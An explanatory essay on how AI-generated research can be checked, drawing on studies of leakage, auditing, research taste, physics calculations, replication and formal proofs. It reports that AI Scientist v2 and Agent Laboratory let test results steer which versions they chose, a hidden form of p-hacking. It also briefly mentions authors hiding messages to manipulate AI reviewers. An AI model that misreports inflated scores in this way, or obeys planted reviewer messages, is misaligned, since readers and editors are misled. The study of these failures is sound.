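Machine-learning researchers usually set aside validation data, separate from the training and test data, to choose between versions of a program. They then measure the chosen version once on the test data, and they can trust that score only because it played no part in the choice.

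Suppose a system develops 20 versions of a program, all of which would get 70% of new examples right, and tests each on 1,000 examples. Luck alone will make some score higher than others. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 73% on average. If the system reports this version, it will claim an improvement of about three percentage points that does not exist, even though every number in its paper is correct.

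Both systems try several versions of a project and use a language model's scores to choose which to develop further. The model has access to the test results. To check whether these affected its choices, Luo and colleagues took sets of five versions that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed only the order of the test results. If the test results had not affected the model's choices, they would have been the same as before.

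In 200 trials with the original scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose the top version 82% of the time and never chose the bottom one. After the reversal, it chose the top version 32% of the time and the bottom one, which now had the best test score, 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory changed less, going from choosing the top version 79% of the time to 44%, and the bottom one from 1% to 10%.

It can make sense to prefer the version with the best test score, since a program that does well in training but badly on the test may only have memorised its examples. The harm comes from then reporting that score as if it had played no part in the choice. A developer who passes the complete results file to the scorer builds this form of p-hacking into the system, probably without noticing.

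The problem looks easy to fix, because the software could withhold the test scores until the choice is final. The developers of the two systems do not appear to have responded publicly to the findings, but both systems are open source, so users could make the change themselves.

### What an auditor needs to see

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could catch these failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which ones did. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

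Luo and colleagues planted some of these flaws by hand and edited the logs to match, because the systems rarely or never trained on test data or misused measures on their own. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The logs and code raised accuracy from 54% to 70% in detecting choices based on test scores, a flaw the systems do produce on their own.

The auditor also raised many false alarms. When given all the available material, it flagged 78% of the flawed projects but also 30% of the sound ones. If 100 papers in 1,000 had a particular flaw, the auditor would flag 78 of those and 270 of the other 900, so only 22% of the flagged papers would have the flaw. If it checked for all four failures and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about three-quarters of completely sound papers for at least one.

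No journal could reject papers on that basis. An editor could still use the auditor to decide which papers to read closely, because 22% of the flagged papers would have the flaw, compared with 10% of papers picked at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, fast model from 2025, and today's models would presumably raise fewer false alarms.

A better model would not remove the need for logs, because no auditor can find 19 discarded versions by reading a paper that doesn't mention them. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. They also warn that automated reviewers can be manipulated, since some human authors have already hidden messages to AI reviewers in their papers.

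### Judging whether a study can test its claim

A complete log may record an honest search in which no study could have refuted the claim. Noticing this takes research judgement, and the evidence on whether models have that judgement is mixed.

The discouraging evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests choosing between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5 on their own, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. *TASTE* includes only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

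That left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Newer models are not obviously better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reports that in a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

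With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would typically score from 40% to 60%, so these results can't rank the models. The overall scores also don't show how agreement varied with the type of pair. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, as they seem to be, it agreed on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in such pairs models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. Developers could probably correct a consistent difference in taste like this more easily than a general lack of judgement.

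The researchers' judgments are also an imperfect standard. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed on only 53% of comparisons. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had little room to think and could not search the web. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed.

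Other judgements by models are unstable. In *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (October 2026), the non-profit AI institute Ai2 reports that small changes to how researchers set up the evaluation can produce very different verdicts. An editor who used such a model could get a different decision by rewording the request.

Models do much better at designing experiments once somebody has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model planned experiments, a separate agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with an estimated 2.3 times less computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

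In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report similar results in political science from *SnyderBench*. The newest models' study designs were better than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but the models mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers add that extending the voting study had seemed remarkable in January but felt almost trivial by November.

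The apparent conflict with TASTE therefore arises partly because the tests measure different things. Researchers comparing two proposals weigh the importance of the questions as well as the quality of the designs, and models seem weaker at judging importance. Design matters more for catching a false effect. A checker has to determine whether a known material could produce the same X-ray pattern, which doesn't require judging whether the claimed material is worth making.

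But Sherburn's models also had the advantage that they could see the results of each experiment and change course, whereas a reviewer has to find the weakness in a finished study by thinking about it. A more direct test would give agents a mix of sound studies and studies that lack one essential control, and count how often they notice the missing control.

### Calculations with a definite answer

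Models do best when a claim can be settled by calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes, with answers that an agent could neither look up nor guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer.

GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Without web access, it still got 46. Two of the problems turned out to have underspecified conventions, so Chandra and colleagues accepted answers in any convention the agents had used.

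Such accuracy matters for checking because few referees will spend a day redoing somebody else's calculation, whereas an agent can do it for every paper. If the agent's result differs from the paper's, somebody still has to work through both versions to decide which is right, but they can usually find the step where the two diverge.

Chandra and colleagues warn against reading too much into the score. A physicist has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation before there is an answer to verify. Their test problems start at that last stage, and most adapt a published method. An agent can do a paper's calculation perfectly and still miss that it is irrelevant to the paper's claim.

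### Collecting new data

Selective analysis can produce a false effect that passes every check on the original data and that only new data will expose. In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Soós and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a replication AI agents can do. They used 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on new data. By rules set in advance, 20 had replicated and 19 had not.

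Like the human teams, the agents had to read the paper, look for new data online, write down a plan, run the analysis and decide whether the claim had held up. The test includes failed replications so that agents have to recognise when a result does not hold, according to *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) from the Center for Open Science, which led the project.

The two best models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, scored about 95% on running the analysis, but the models did badly at finding the data. The new data for 19 of the claims were available on the web, yet no model found all the necessary sources for more than three of these claims. The best model found at least one necessary source for 12.

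To keep this from affecting the later stages, Nguyen and colleagues gave the agents the data that the human teams had used. Even so, GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team on only 30 of the 39 claims. The other models did worse, and GPT-5-mini matched 19. An agent that always answered "replicated" would have matched 20.

Some mistakes came from code that ran without an error message. In the main test, the agents translated the analysis into Python, which made the code less likely to crash. But a faulty translation could change the numbers, and the agent would then draw its conclusion from the wrong result. Agents also did worse when they had to write the analysis themselves from the paper's description.

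All four models are now old, so current models would probably find more data and make fewer mistakes in translation. A more lasting limitation is that about half of the claims came from experiments, for which a human team had to recruit new participants. The benchmark leaves that work out, and Nguyen and colleagues propose testing it in future. Agents can already write the questionnaire and analyse the answers, but they can't shorten a two-year diet trial.

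Suppose researchers in a field publish 1,000 claims a year and test 50 of them on new data. If agents raise the number of claims to 10,000 and help laboratories test 100, twice as many claims get tested, but the share tested falls from 5% to 1%. Checks on the original data would remove some of the false claims first, but the backlog of untested claims will still grow in any field where agents speed up analysis more than they speed up data collection.

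How quickly a false result can be checked varies greatly by field. Elections, share prices and hospital records supply new data whether or not anyone plans a replication, so an AI agent can test an old claim as soon as the data appear. But testing whether a childhood habit affects health at 60 requires waiting decades for the participants to reach that age.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid most of these problems by using a proof assistant such as Lean. It rejects a proof if any step does not follow by fixed rules from the axioms or from something already proved, however well the author writes.

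In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). A computer had checked the final proof, so referees did not need to read everything the agents wrote, which no group of referees could have done in that time.

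The agents' failed attempts don't weaken that result. Each additional test a researcher runs on null data raises the chance of a false positive, but a proof assistant without bugs never accepts a proof of a false statement, however many attempts an agent submits. Because extra attempts don't add false positives, more searching is better in formal mathematics.

Proof assistants also avoid the experimenter's regress. Believers in cold fusion could blame a failed replication on the wrong palladium or an unskilled experimenter. An author whose proof is rejected can't blame the way it was checked, and has to repair the failed step or give up the claim.

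A proof assistant establishes that the formal statement is true, but people still have to check that it means what they think it means. In the Navier–Stokes case, a reader has to notice the outside force. Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof, though, and the work doesn't grow with the number of agents.

Fields without such a check must rely on weaker ones. Ding and colleagues rank formal proof as the strongest check, followed by software tests, physical measurements, human judgement and a model's own assessment. They found nine research systems that ran in a closed loop, using each result to decide what to do next. In seven, the loop consisted only of mechanical re-runs, and for another, the developers offered no outside check of their claim. The only system with an externally validated check in its loop predated language-model agents.

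A model's judgment of its own results is a poor substitute for an outside check. Ding and colleagues cite a finding by the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry system, that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. GPT-4 is an old model, but a newer model that judges its own results still has no outside evidence to correct it.

Proof assistants work partly because the person or agent being checked cannot alter the check, and empirical researchers can borrow this feature. An ordinary program can apply a decision rule that the researcher fixed in advance, or keep the test data locked away until the analysis is final. Preregistration rules and the λ correction for selective reporting serve the same purpose for p-values. None of these can certify that a claim about the world is true, because that also depends on whether the researchers measured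 what they thought they were measuring.

Polywater would have passed most of these checks. A good reviewer could have asked what was in the tubes, but somebody still had to analyse the liquid to find out.
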